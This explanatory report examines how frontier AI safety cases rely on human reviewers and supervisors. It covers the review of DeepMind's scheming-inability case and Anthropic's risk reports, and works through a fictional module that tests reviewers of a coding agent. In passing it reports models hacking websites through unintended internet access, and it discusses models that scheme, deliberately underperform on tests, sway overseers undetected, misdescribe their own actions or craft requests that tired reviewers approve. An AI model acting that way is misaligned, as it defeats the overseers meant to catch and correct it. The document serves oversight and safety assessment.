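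A gap between believed and measured speed would matter for safety even if AI now makes everyone faster. People who misjudge how long a task took, when they could have timed it, may be no better at judging how many faults they missed. It is unknown whether the gap is still as wide, because METR could no longer measure the real speed. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers reported a median threefold speed-up. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier experiment.

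Survey answers are therefore weak evidence that people use a tool safely, much like a controller's rating of her own situation awareness. The follow-up also shows a practical problem for studies of supervision, which is that as fewer people agree to work without AI, it becomes harder to measure how well they would have done alone.

### More work than people can review

People can also review an agent's work after it has finished, as programmers review a colleague's code before adding it to a product. This avoids the interruptions, but someone needs time to do the review.

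In October 2026 Anthropic stated that the code its engineers contributed per day had reached more than 45 times the 2024 level. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) described this as a 45-fold rise in productivity, which is too generous, because more code is not necessarily more useful work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported lower figures. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the median estimate among 130 research staff was that their output had risen about fourfold. The figures of 8 and 45 may count different things, since the first is for code merged into the company's software and the second is for code contributed.

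For a reviewer, however, the amount of code matters even if much of it is padding. Suppose an engineer produced 100 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague could review 300 lines an hour:

| Output compared with 2024 | Lines per day | Time to review them all | Share reviewed in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 20 minutes | 100% |
| 8 times | 800 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 38% |
| 45 times | 4,500 | 15 hours | 7% |

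At 45 times the output, reviewing one engineer's code would take two people a full working day. If a colleague spends an hour on it and catches 80% of the faults in what she reads, she will catch about 5% of all the faults. She could skim all the code instead, but then she would catch less than 80% of the faults in it.

Anthropic may be an extreme case, but there are signs of the same growth elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate these times, so they are rough.

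In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to supervise an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on those answers, or on borderline grades. They also wanted clear responsibilities, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a sense that their contribution mattered, and contact with other supervisors. The study was small and qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how often supervisors catch errors. But the ability to intervene depends partly on motivation, so boredom makes human review a weaker safeguard.

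These findings undermine the claim that a person reviews all of an AI system's work, unless the safety case also shows that there are enough reviewers with enough time. A narrower claim is still possible, for example that two people review every change to the code that controls customers' passwords. The case would then need to explain how those changes are identified and what covers the rest. Part of the answer may be what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many outputs and change the system, instead of correcting outputs one at a time. This can prevent later faults, but not the ones that first reveal the pattern.

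The multiple will be out of date within months, but the shortage of reviewing time will probably get worse with each model. A developer that wants to count human review as a safeguard could measure it by planting known faults among real changes and counting how many the reviewers find, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its study. It would have to repeat the test for each new model, because reviewers who have learned where one model tends to go wrong may look in the wrong places for the next model's mistakes.

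## Whether frontier AI safety cases need a separate part on people

A safety case needs evidence about people only if its argument relies on them. Several safety cases and risk reports published by AI companies rely on staff to notice when a model misbehaves, though it can take careful reading to find where.

### Where current safety cases rely on people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write one of the first templates, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which covers cyberattacks. The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, such as an amateur who uses the model to break into the computers that run a power grid. The developer then tests the model on hacking exercises that stand in for the easiest of these attacks. A model that fails at the easy attacks is very unlikely to manage the harder ones.

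This argument doesn't depend on anyone noticing or stopping anything, and people appear in it only as attackers. AISI calls the template a proof of concept in its summary of the work, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. It adds that a full safety case would also need arguments about the organisation, for example that the relevant staff have the right knowledge and training.

For some risks, companies no longer rely only on their models being unable to cause harm. Anthropic has released models with filters against bioweapons requests since May 2025, and it would not need the filters if it were sure that the models could not help. The filters depend on people for at least two tasks, vetting anyone who works without them and reading what they flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how both went wrong. Until April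 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of their checks could not have stopped a would-be attacker. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so no flags reached a reviewer. Testing how well reviewers judge flags would not have revealed this problem.

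In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic thought serious harm would be "highly plausible" if AI models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. It thought the likelihood would depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them. Any reassurance about the risk therefore depends partly on monitoring by staff.

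In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) goes through the claims in Anthropic's August 2026 report. One claim is that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misbehaviour is likely to be mitigated, partly because a model that attempted it would probably get caught. Mowshowitz doubts this. In an Anthropic test, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Staff found out only in a later review, which they began after similar trouble at OpenAI. This is a single lapse, but it is direct evidence about whether staff notice misbehaviour.

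Some of the evidence from staff is also weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that section's conclusion. Among other things, METR doubted Anthropic's staff survey, because METR's own research shows how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at first like a pure inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which here means knowing what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then presented tests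 to show that the model fell short.

The claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm under ordinary company oversight rests on a further claim, that people under the same oversight cannot cause such harm. That oversight consists largely of DeepMind's own staff, so the argument depends on them catching any less stealthy model.

### The external review of DeepMind's case

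The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they worked from public documents, whereas METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report for its own review.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they would not simply adopt each other's views. The team then checked the logic, weighed the test results and worked out how an AI system inside Google could cause severe harm. DeepMind had not published a description of the whole system, so the reviewers drew up their own, with 11 parts, including the person who sets the task and the person who reviews the output. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these parts, the language model.

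Finally, Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not justified its conclusion. The first concerned the tests. In the second, on human oversight, they objected that DeepMind had not specified who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly those people can act. DeepMind described its evidence about employees as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with staff.

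They also offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe economic harm. Both events were accidents, but they still count against DeepMind's claim, which covers anything that people under ordinary oversight might do.

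The reviewers thought the comparison with employees had other weaknesses too. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can check, and many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. Supervisors may trust the model too much or grow tired of alerts. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, which is worrying when those people are the safeguard. DeepMind had acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including that companies might save money by supervising AI less closely than staff, but had not resolved them.

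The third counter-case was that tests of a product are not enough to justify deploying it. The reviewers gave four reasons:

- The developer may update the model after testing it.
- The testing software may be faulty, or the model may have tampered with it.
- Managers may weaken oversight under commercial pressure.
- The staff who run the tests may lack the competence, or work in a culture that discourages them from reporting problems.

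The last two reasons concern people inside the company, whom a study of users would miss. For a similar reason, the US nuclear regulator reviews the design team as well as the control room.

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as research. The reviewers held it to the stricter standard, the one for deployment decisions. The published review contains no reply from DeepMind.

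In their first reading, the reviewers noticed that DeepMind called its case an inability argument, although the discussion of oversight made it look more like a control argument, in which safeguards prevent the harm. This was the most useful finding for human factors, because someone who relied on the label would not think to ask for evidence about people.

### Argue only about the model

In August 2024, AISI considered inability arguments enough for certain severe risks from the models of the time, such as irreversible loss of human control. These arguments are practical because a developer can test the model before release, and a convincing result applies to every customer.

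AISI itself says the argument weakens as test results approach the level that would count as dangerous. The tests may miss an ability, or the model may deliberately underperform. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards work, and some of those safeguards will probably be people.

An inability argument of this kind also leaves out ordinary mistakes. A model too weak to plan a cyberattack can still delete a customer database by accident, and a deployer may be relying on a programmer to prevent that.

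### Argue about the whole system in one case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from safety researchers at the University of York, proposes a single argument that covers the model, the equipment around it and the people who use it. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top layer is an ethical argument that the system distributes its benefits and risks fairly. The middle layer is a safety argument for each system in its setting, and the bottom layer contains arguments about the models inside it. Human oversight belongs in the middle layer, alongside other controls such as monitoring and backup equipment.

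They argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own. For example, a model that explains how to make a biological weapon is dangerous only if someone has the motive and materials to make one. But they accept that some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests, is a concern in any setting, and that developers should make sure their models do not do it.

One of their examples shows the kind of problem a combined argument can help find. An AI system recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in dose can harm the patient. Clinicians had made large changes in 3% of cases, but the model recommended them in 35%. The researchers retrained it to avoid large changes, and the figure fell to 8%. A developer who measured only the model's overall results might never have looked for these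 changes.

The remaining 8% is still 170 of 2,160 recommendations. If a hospital relied on doctors to reject the dangerous ones, its safety case would need a test of whether they did. A combined case has a place for that evidence but doesn't ensure that anyone collects it.

Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, make a related objection to how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. They read one group of researchers as implying that arguments about organisation and training matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that careful organisation may matter more for the most capable systems, because people understand those systems least. This seems right for any safety case that depends on safeguards, since the safeguards have to prevent more when the model is more capable.

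The York approach is harder to apply to a model that thousands of companies use, because each use needs its own middle layer. Habli and colleagues allow for several system arguments in one case. However, their structure is a template, and they see an urgent need for worked examples on real systems.

### Leave people to the deployer

Another example from Habli and colleagues suggests why a developer might be the wrong author for the middle layer. Nurses in intensive care sometimes start a drug before the written prescription arrives because the patient cannot wait. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would prevent this. The hospital could discover this practice by watching its wards, but a model developer would be unlikely to know about it.

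The essay *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, by a security specialist at a software company, extends this into a general rule. It calls the belief that safety is finished where a product is made the "factory-gate fallacy". Under US banking guidance from 2011, each bank must manage the risk that a quantitative model is wrong or misused, even if a vendor built it.

At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argued against assuming that a system developed for one context will work in another. She was discussing self-driving cars, but the same applies to evidence about human supervisors, so a test on programmers shows little about how well nurses would supervise.

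But deployers may not be ready for the job. According to the essay, 70% of banking firms already use AI agents in some way, but fewer than 12% describe their governance strategy as well defined and resourced. Deployers also depend on the developer for information. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may update a model outside the deployer's control, sometimes without notice. A hospital could test its doctors with a model in March and find in April that the model now makes different mistakes.

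### Give people their own module

Human factors specialists worry instead that nobody will do this work unless someone asks for it separately. Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, find few international standards on human factors, safety and AI. They note that the next edition of the main standard for safety-related electronic systems refers more clearly to AI and cybersecurity, but its treatment of human factors remains limited and largely implicit. They want human factors to get comparable attention, with explicit requirements throughout a system's life.

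Vatn and Myklebust ask for standards and do not propose a module in a safety case, but the DeepMind review supports extending their argument to one. DeepMind tested the model's stealth in five ways and its situational awareness in 11, but covered its claim about human oversight in a short paragraph. A separate module on people, with its own claims, would have made the missing evidence about staff obvious.

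Developers might fill in the module whether or not it mattered. A developer with a sound inability argument would learn little about safety from studying its users' workload, and readers would have another document to read. A separate module also wouldn't guarantee good evidence. The SESAR projects, for example, reached their final reviews with most human performance issues still open.

### What EU law requires

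The EU AI Act's division of work between companies resembles the deployer's position, but the Act assigns more work to the provider, the company that puts a system on the market.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires about people |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits, guard against over-relying on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
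| Article 26 | Deployers of those systems | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep logs |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers who sign it; its safety chapter is for the most capable models | Assess and reduce severe risks. The level of human oversight is one of the factors to consider |

A system counts as high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or medical triage, so Article 14 does not cover a frontier model merely because it is powerful. But under Article 25, a company that turns a general product into a high-risk one can take on the provider's duties. For example, a software firm that adapts a chatbot to rank job applicants might have to meet Article 14 itself.

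Articles 14 and 26 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check which date now applies to them. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Following the code is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties.

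Article 14 usefully lists what overseers need, but it does not set a failure rate. A provider could supply a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about over-reliance, and still not know how often people press the button in time.

### Three questions that decide the matter

A reviewer can check whether the main case relies on people by assuming that everyone who is supposed to notice, approve or stop something fails to do so. If the conclusion still holds, the developer can leave out a part on people and explain why. Otherwise, each human action that the argument needs should have its own claim and evidence. AISI's cyber argument holds under this assumption, but DeepMind's scheming argument does not, because without effective oversight a model might cause severe harm with very little stealth.

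*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that safety risk management normally starts by identifying a system's likely users and operating environment. This is easiest when a developer uses its own model, as in DeepMind's safety case, which covered only internal use. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's August risk report also covers a model that the company will use only internally. A developer in this position employs the supervisors, sets their workload and can test them, so it has little excuse for leaving out evidence about them.

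A developer that sells an agent directly can study its customers and run trials with them, but one that sells other companies access to the agent may know almost nothing about the people who use it. It can still state what its safety argument requires of them, and each deployer can then show whether its own staff meet those requirements.

**Does the evidence about people outlast a model release?** Some of it should:

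| Evidence | After a new model |
|---|---|
| Who may stop the model, and whether they know it | Keep, if the staff and rules are the same |
| How long it takes to shut the model down | Keep, but check whether the new model can do harm faster |
| How often people notice one dangerous request among many harmless ones | Probably keep, unless the number of requests changes a lot |
| How many of the model's mistakes reviewers catch | Repeat, because the mistakes will differ |
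| How often the model talks people into a bad decision | Repeat |

People may also watch a more accurate model less closely, as David Bates of Harvard warned at the National Academies workshop.

There is little time to repeat the tests. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. DeepMind expected its scheming case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. If Barrett and colleagues had started their three-month review on the day the case came out, about one month of that period would have remained when they finished. The six of them could have finished in about three weeks by working full time, but a company would have to arrange that in advance.

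The best practical reason to give people a separate part in any safety case that relies on them is probably that it makes the evidence easier to update for a new model. If the human evidence is scattered through a long report, a developer in a hurry will either copy all of it forward or drop it. Collecting it in one place, with each result marked as lasting or tied to a particular model, lets the developer keep the shutdown times and spend the few weeks available checking whether reviewers still catch the new model's mistakes.

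## Drafting a user and operator module for a frontier AI safety case

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent to businesses, including an insurance company. The insurer's programmers give the agent tasks, and it writes code, runs commands and changes files on the insurer's computers. An automated check blocks most of the dangerous commands. The agent sends the remaining risky commands to a reviewer at the insurer, who approves or rejects each request. The developer, the insurer and their test results are fictional and illustrate how to write a module on people.

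The main safety case argues that severe damage, such as exposing customers' medical records, is acceptably unlikely. It assumes that about 20 harmful requests a year get past the automated check at a customer of this size, and that no more than 2 of them go ahead. Reviewers therefore have to catch at least 90% of these requests, and the module has to show whether they do.

### The people involved

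The author starts with roles. Gaube and colleagues provide a template that separates the people doing the task from those overseeing it, and asks about each group's skills, duties and authority. For this agent, the main entries might be:

| Role | Employer | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users: programmers who set the agent's tasks | Insurer | Their own tasks and the finished code | Their own tasks |
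| Reviewers: staff who decide on risky requests | Insurer | Each request, one at a time | Any request, and the agent at this company |
| Supervising staff | Developer | Patterns across all customers | The agent everywhere |

At a small company, one programmer might both set the task and approve the requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people who use agents often have to do both jobs at once. A programmer with a deadline has a reason to approve requests, so test results from the insurer's separate reviewers would not apply there.

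### Finding and ranking the credited actions

Next, the author copies out every sentence in the main case that depends on somebody doing something. Words such as "approve", "monitor" and "escalate" are easy to search for, but sentences that don't mention a person are easier to miss. For example, "Unusual activity is investigated" depends on one person noticing the activity and perhaps another investigating it. If nobody at the developer can say who these people are, the main case has a gap that user testing won't fill.

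The author then ranks the actions by how bad a failure would be and whether anything else would prevent the harm. Safety-critical task analysis uses similar criteria. Ranking by likelihood would be unreliable, because the figure of 20 harmful requests a year is an estimate that might not hold for the next model.

| Credited action | If the person fails | What else might prevent harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
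| Reviewer rejects a harmful request | The agent exposes or deletes customer records | Backups, but only for deletion | High |
| Insurer's manager keeps enough reviewers on each shift | Every request gets less attention | Nothing | High |
| Programmer understands what the agent may do, and limits its access | The agent can reach data it does not need | The reviewer, for actions that need approval | High |
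| Developer's staff spot a pattern and suspend the agent | The same fault recurs at other customers | Reviewers at each customer | Medium |
| Programmer reads the code before it goes live | Faulty code reaches customers | Automated tests | Medium |

The author should also check when each request appears. The insurer can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back medical records that the agent has put online. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after an irreversible action is only notifying the person. If the agent uploads a file and then asks whether the link can stay public, the main case cannot credit the reviewer with preventing the leak.

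### Writing claims that could turn out false

A full module would cover all five actions. The three with high priority lead to these claims:

| Name | Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | For each high-risk type of action, at least 90% of users know whether the agent can take it without asking | Professional programmers, default settings, current version of the agent |
| Catching | Reviewers reject at least 90% of harmful requests | About 30 seconds per request, a reviewer who did not set the task, current model |
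| Staffing | On every shift, the deployer has enough reviewers to give each request 30 seconds | Eight-hour shifts, reviewers who have passed the developer's test |

Somebody has to be able to check each condition, for example by looking up whether a reviewer has passed the test. The claim that reviewers will catch mistakes also needs a condition that the screen shows them the command itself and the files it will affect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* explains that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command.

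### Do users understand what the agent may do?

A survey would be the easiest evidence to collect, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use agents. 73% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what the agents claimed.

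A better test is to ask users for predictions and check the answers. The developer shows 40 of the insurer's programmers their own settings and has them predict what the agent could do next without asking permission. All 40 know that it can edit files in the project folder. Only 22 (55%) realise that approving a script lets the agent run everything in it.

The understanding claim therefore fails for scripts, which is a realistic weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but could contain any code. It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and users' review of requests contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved users who had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and 31 involved requests that did not make the effects clear (some reports involved both).

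The developer would do better to change the request so that it lists what the script does than to respond with a training video. The developer should then repeat the test with different programmers, because the first 40 now know the answer.

### Do reviewers catch harmful actions?

The developer can test this by planting harmful requests among the real ones. Airports have long tested X-ray screeners in a similar way. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener finds it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

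Planted threats have to look real. A screener who spots one because it looks fake might still miss a real weapon. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied an airport where screeners found 88% of the planted threats. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

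For the coding agent, the developer takes harmful commands that the agent produced in earlier tests and changes the file names to match the insurer's systems. If a reviewer approves one of these commands, the software discards it. Over several weeks, reviewers catch 45 of the 60 commands.

That is a rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 85%. The claim of 90% fails, and a larger test probably wouldn't change that, because even the top of the range is below 90%. The main case allows for 2 of the 20 harmful requests to go ahead each year. At 75%, 5 would go ahead, and at 62%, nearly 8 would.

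The developer could add a second reviewer, though two people reviewing the same misleading request may make the same mistake. A stronger option is to prevent the agent from taking the most dangerous actions, for example by removing its access to medical records. If this restriction cut the harmful requests from 20 a year to 5, the main case would hold even at the 62% catch rate.

If the developer changes the design and tests again, it has to decide beforehand how many misses to allow. As in medical device testing, a small sample needs a nearly perfect result:

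| Misses allowed | Planted requests needed to show at least 90% | Chance that a team with a true rate of 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

Twenty-nine catches in a row are enough because a team with a true catch rate of 90% would manage that only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). But the shorter test would also fail most good teams, so a developer that thinks its reviewers are good should choose the longer one. The developer must not keep testing until its reviewers make 29 catches in a row, since a team below 90% could eventually pass that way.

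The test can also overstate reviewers' catch rate if harmful requests are too common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. The insurer handles about 150,000 requests a year (600 on each of 250 shifts), so 20 harmful ones would be one in 7,500. If the developer plants two per shift, the test takes 30 shifts, and harmful requests are still about 25 times as common as in normal work. The real catch rate is therefore probably below 75%.

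People can supervise an agent badly even when harmful requests are frequent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked only 60% of those seven. The figure is still only about 68% if we exclude a fairly harmless phone call to an airport, which most people allowed. Yan also found that 94% of the necessary actions went ahead. The developer should measure this too, because a reviewer who rejected every action would block all the harmful ones.

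Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the visible tests did not detect. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so the module should not use reviewers' confidence as evidence.

Their results also suggest spacing out the planted requests. Right after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but if seeing a mistake makes people alert only briefly, a second planted request soon after the first will be unusually easy to catch.

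It would be a mistake for the insurer to offer its record of careful code review as further evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Programmers working on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action, so the developer can't assume that customers in high-risk industries will be more careful. These figures are self-reported, and the real ones could be higher.

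### Is there enough time to review?

Reviewing 600 requests a shift at 30 seconds each takes 5 hours. If an insurer has one reviewer on an 8-hour shift, that reviewer has 3 hours left for breaks and difficult cases.

| Requests per shift | Review time | Does it fit one reviewer's shift? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5 hours | Yes |
| 960 | 8 hours | Only with no breaks |
| 1,200 | 10 hours | No |

If the volume doubles and the insurer does not add a reviewer, each request gets at most 24 seconds. The catch rate measured at 30 seconds then no longer applies, even though someone still approves or rejects every request.

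The evidence for the staffing claim should be staff rotas and logs of how long each request took. Suppose the logs show an average of 600 requests a shift, but 1,100 on each of the two days before a software release. Each of those days needs more than 9 hours of review, so the claim fails when programmers are most impatient for an answer. The insurer could schedule a second reviewer for those days.

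Many deployers would have no evidence to present. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

### Assumptions for deployers

The developer cannot staff the insurer's review desk, so it has to state what it expects of the insurer. In a modular safety case, this belongs in an assurance contract. The developer should also decide what happens if an expectation is not met:

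| The developer assumes that | The deployer shows this with | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Each request gets about 30 seconds | Logs of volume and review time | The agent pauses when the queue is too long for the reviewers on shift |
| The reviewer did not set the task | Account records | The software sends the request to someone else |
| High-risk actions always need approval | Current settings | The agent refuses to take them |
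| Reviewers can stop the agent without asking a manager | A practice stop every three months | The developer suspends high-risk actions |

The first three are stronger than a contract clause because the software enforces them. But it can't enforce everything. For example, a reviewer may have permission to stop the agent but believe her manager would be angry if she did.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot really exercise independent judgement. Its proposed remedies include a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence, and one named person responsible for the safety of the whole system. The insurer should put that person's name in its reply to the developer.

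Mitchell and colleagues also want deployers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their skills. These are sensible duties to include, but their position paper does not test whether the measures work. The module should not assume that they raise the catch rate until the planted requests show an increase.

### Monitoring and reopening the module

A result can go out of date without anyone changing the agent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The developer should therefore keep planting requests after launch and decide in advance what will make it reopen the module:

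| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | The catching test, and a check of how many requests it makes |
| New permissions, or a new layout for requests | The understanding and catching tests |
| More than 720 requests per reviewer per shift (6 hours' work) for a week | The staffing calculation |
| Three misses in the latest 61 planted requests | The catching test, after finding the cause |
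| A harmful action goes ahead | Every claim that should have prevented it |

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends that developers state which changes to a model or its use would invalidate their case.

A new model can add to reviewers' work even if it is about as accurate as the old one. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a way to test an agent and its human reviewers together, measuring their combined reliability, the amount of review and the cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites one of its results, for two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. If the insurer's review work grew by the same proportion after a change of model, 5 hours would become about 6 hours 40 minutes.

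### An independent assessor

The module should name an assessor who did not build the agent, write the module or stand to gain from its release. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend that assessors set out to show that the system is not safe, to counter the authors' bias towards their own argument. They also suggest that assessors decide for themselves which parts are weakest before reading the developer's opinion. If important information is missing, an assessor in close contact with the developer can send the case back at once instead of spending weeks trying to reconstruct the information.

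For this module, the assessor needs the planted requests, the raw results and the insurer's logs, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. She should write some of the planted requests herself, because the developer might unintentionally choose easy ones.

She should reject the draft as it stands. Users misunderstand scripts, reviewers miss too many harmful requests, and the insurer has too few reviewers before each release. The developer learned this from 40 programmers and 60 planted requests, which is far less harmful than learning it from a leak of medical records.

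### What older methods don't cover

Nuclear plants and air traffic control centres choose their operators and train them for months, but the developer of a coding agent may never learn who uses it. Skill made a difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The developer could require people to pass a short test with planted requests before they can approve high-risk actions. That would exclude some of the weakest reviewers, but the person who passed the test may not be the one approving the actions, and even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the faults.

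Task analysis works well for filling a petrol tanker because the steps are much the same every time. A coding agent might redesign a website in the morning and move a database in the afternoon, so nobody can list all its tasks. The module can list harmful consequences instead. Yan used four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. This makes the analysis manageable, but someone has to assign each tool to the right category. When Yan used an AI model for this, a simulated ban on a category failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it. Users who could set their own rule for each category mostly chose "ask me each time", then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. They blocked fewer of these actions overall than people who were asked about every action.

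A control room may stay largely the same for years, while a new model can arrive within months. Vatn and Myklebust note that systems based on machine learning have no clear point at which user testing is finished. Continuous planting helps, because the developer doesn't have to organise a new trial for each model. But at two planted requests per shift, even the 29-request test takes 15 shifts, or three working weeks. If the developer released a new model every month, each result would arrive only about a week before the model was replaced. Combining results from several customers would be faster but could hide a customer with poor reviewers. The planted requests also come from mistakes that earlier models made, and the new model may make different ones.

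Finally, a coding agent, unlike an infusion pump, can explain why the user should approve its request, and its explanation may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own actions, and that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily. One remedy is to have separate software list what a command would change, and to make the reviewer decide before she sees the agent's explanation. Wu and colleagues' survey gives this some indirect support, since people who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four types of risky action. But software can't always work out what a script will do without running it. Also, if the developer trains its next model on reviewers' decisions, the model could learn to write requests that tired people approve.

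### A checklist for assessors

| Question | Sign that the module is only paper |
|---|---|
| Which human actions does the main case need? | The module lists training courses but no actions |
| Who performs each one, and can they stop the agent? | The answer is "the user" or "appropriate staff" |
| Where does the required success rate come from? | The developer chose it after seeing the results |
| Who took part in the tests? | The developer's own engineers |
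| How common and how realistic were the planted requests? | Reviewers had a perfect score in a session where half the requests were harmful |
| How many harmless requests did reviewers reject? | Nobody counted |
| How long does each request get on the busiest day? | The module gives an average, or a policy that reviewers "will have sufficient time" |
| Which deployers have shown that they meet the assumptions? | The assumptions appear only in the terms of service |
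| What changed in the module after the last new model? | The date |
| What did the last assessor make the developer fix? | Nothing |
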